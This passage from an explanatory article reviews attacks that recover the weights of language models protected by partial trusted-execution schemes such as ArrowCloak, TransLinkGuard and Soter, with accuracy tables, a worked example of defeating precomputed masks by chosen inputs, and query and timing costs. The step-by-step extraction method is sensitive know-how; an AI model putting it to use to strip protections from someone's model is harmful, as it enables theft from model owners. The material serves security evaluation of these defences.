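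| TSQP | 40.46 | 90.53 |
| TransLinkGuard | 41.04 | 90.59 |
| ArrowCloak | 40.97 | 90.33 |
| Common form | 39.69 | 89.97 |

The white-box reference was 91.11% and the black-box reference 62.51%, so the attacker did almost as well as someone with the undisguised weights.

ArrowCloak's 40.97% is close to what guessing would score on these ten combinations (six have two labels, three have three and one has a hundred), so it is not evidence of strong protection, even though it is more than 20 points below the black-box reference. A network with scrambled weights produces nonsense even if the scrambling is easy to undo. NNSplitter leaves about 99.998% of the weights unchanged, yet it scores 39.61% on the same test. The test shows only that the disguise breaks the model for someone who doesn't try to remove it. A real attacker would at least start from the public checkpoint and reach 62.51%.

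Collapse's average of 1.45 times the black-box reference is lower than the 4.28 times in Zhang and colleagues' tests because the references differ. Zhang and colleagues' black-box attackers often scored below 25%, which left much more room for improvement. In the Collapse experiments, even the undisguised weights gave only 1.46 times the black-box accuracy.

Each combination was run with one seed, so differences of a point or two between schemes mean little. Most of the language scores correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 512 or 1,024, which suggests fairly small test samples. Still, chance can't plausibly explain an average gap of 28 points between Collapse and the black-box reference. In a separate check with three attack runs on BERT and MNLI, the attack put every column of the common form in its correct place.

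The black-box reference may be too low. One per cent of SST-2 is about 670 sentences, and BERT scored only 58.2% after training on that much data, although it usually does far better with several hundred examples. Better training would reduce the attacker's advantage from the disguised weights, but it would not change the finding that Collapse nearly matches the white-box reference.

### Mixing columns and rows

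The extended form that Zhou and colleagues propose also hides the column directions. It makes each disguised column by combining two original ones, and mixes the rows the same way. In the small example above, adding half the second private column to the first turns (1, 0) into (2, 1.5). The new column points at 37°, which matches none of the public columns (6°, 54° and 16°).

The GPU receives the input XM_X and the weights

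M_X⁻¹(W + S + L)M_W

where M_X and M_W are the mixing matrices. M_X cancels in the product, and the TEE then removes M_W and the masks. The mixing matrices and their inverses consist almost entirely of zeros, so this is cheap. In the researchers' prototype, a BERT block took about as long as with ArrowCloak.

Against the extended form, Collapse averaged 62.23% accuracy over nine combinations, about the same as the black-box reference. Results ranged from 0.78 to 1.31 times the reference. The highest ratio was for the smaller Qwen model on SST-2, where the attacker reached 66.94%, compared with 51.17% without the disguised weights. An attacker who discarded recovered weights that didn't help, keeping the better of the two models for each combination, would average about 65.6%. That is three points above the black-box reference, so this attack gains little from the disguised weights.

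However, Zhou and colleagues used Collapse as they had built it for the earlier schemes. It assumes that each disguised column comes from one original column, which is not true in the extended form. They acknowledge this, do not claim general security, and leave attacks designed for the extended form to future work.

One such attack might search for pairs of public columns that combine to approximate a disguised column. Each of BERT's 768-column matrices has only about 295,000 column pairs, so the search would be fast. Mixing the rows as well makes the attack harder because the attacker must undo both mixings, but each disguised row also combines only two original rows.

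GroupCover, an earlier scheme, mixes larger groups of weight vectors. Zhou and colleagues point out that it groups vectors by how close they are to each other, so the public checkpoint may help an attacker guess the groups. Choosing the pairs at random avoids that weakness.

### Sending chosen values to the TEE

The attack in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, from February 2026, needs neither a public checkpoint nor labelled data. It exploits a shortcut in how the TEE hides the inputs it sends to the GPU. In TransLinkGuard, the TEE adds a random mask m to the input of one feed-forward matrix W, shuffles the result, and later subtracts the mask's effect, mW. Computing mW for a fresh mask takes the TEE more than 70 milliseconds per layer for LLaMA-3-8B. The shortcut is to store ten masks with their effects and blend them at random, which reduces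 the time to 0.23 milliseconds.

But every blend is a combination of the same ten masks, so an attacker can learn to remove it. Suppose the TEE has only one stored mask and the input has three numbers. The attacker sends (0, 0, 0) and gets (2, 4, 2), so the shuffled mask is always a multiple of (1, 2, 1). The attacker then sends (1, 0, 0) and gets (3, 6, 4). Subtracting 1 from the third number leaves (3, 6, 3), which is a multiple of the mask. Subtracting 1 from the first or second number instead doesn't leave a multiple, so the secret permutation moves the first number to third place.

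With ten stored masks, the attack on LLaMA-3-8B took 14,346 queries and 6.2 minutes per layer. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. The recovered model scored 82.34% on the mathematics test GSM8K, the same as the original. It ran at 240 tokens per second instead of 18 because it no longer needed the trusted execution environment (TEE). Storing more masks only lengthened the attack proportionally.

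The attacker has to control the values that enter the TEE partway through the model, so an honest-but-curious device owner could not carry out the attack. Soter and TSQP include checks meant to detect tampering with the GPU's results, but the checks use the same shortcut, and the researchers bypassed them too. The researchers tested simulations of the protection methods, not complete products.

A TEE that computes the effect of a fresh mask each time would resist this attack but would be very slow. In one test, the wait for the first token rose from 3.61 seconds to 187 seconds.

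### Models without a public ancestor

Most of these attacks would fail, at least in part, against a model whose owner trained it from scratch. Judging by the steps of each attack, an attacker without a suitable public checkpoint could still recover the following:

| Attack | What the attacker still recovers |
|---|---|
| Attack on ShadowNet | the filters, but not their positions |
| ArrowMatch | no matches, because there is nothing to compare the columns with |
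| ArrowRevelio | the mask direction, but not the order or scale of the columns |
| Collapse | columns without low-rank masks, but in an unknown order and at unknown scales |
| Attack on precomputed noise | the complete weights |

Liu and colleagues provide indirect evidence about attacks on models without a public ancestor. They ran ArrowRevelio on a fine-tuned GPT-2, using a checkpoint that had the same architecture but came from a separate training run. The attack matched only 0.09% of the columns, and the resulting model scored 51.83% on SST-2, close to guessing. With the checkpoint the victim was fine-tuned from, the attack matched every column and the resulting model scored 91.06%. The evidence is indirect because the victim did have a public ancestor. A direct test would be to attack a model trained from scratch.

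Training from scratch would not protect every scheme equally. LoRO does not shuffle or scale the columns, so Collapse's step for removing low-rank masks should recover the original weights in their original order. That step needs no public checkpoint if each new key uses new mask directions. With Soter, the attacker lacks only one number per matrix.

All of these attacks assume that the TEE's contents stay secret, and the researchers left hardware attacks out of scope. Zhou and colleagues cite others who have recovered weights by causing memory errors or by monitoring the connections between the processor, memory and GPU. An attacker who reads the key out of the TEE this way could undo any of these transformations, including the extended form.
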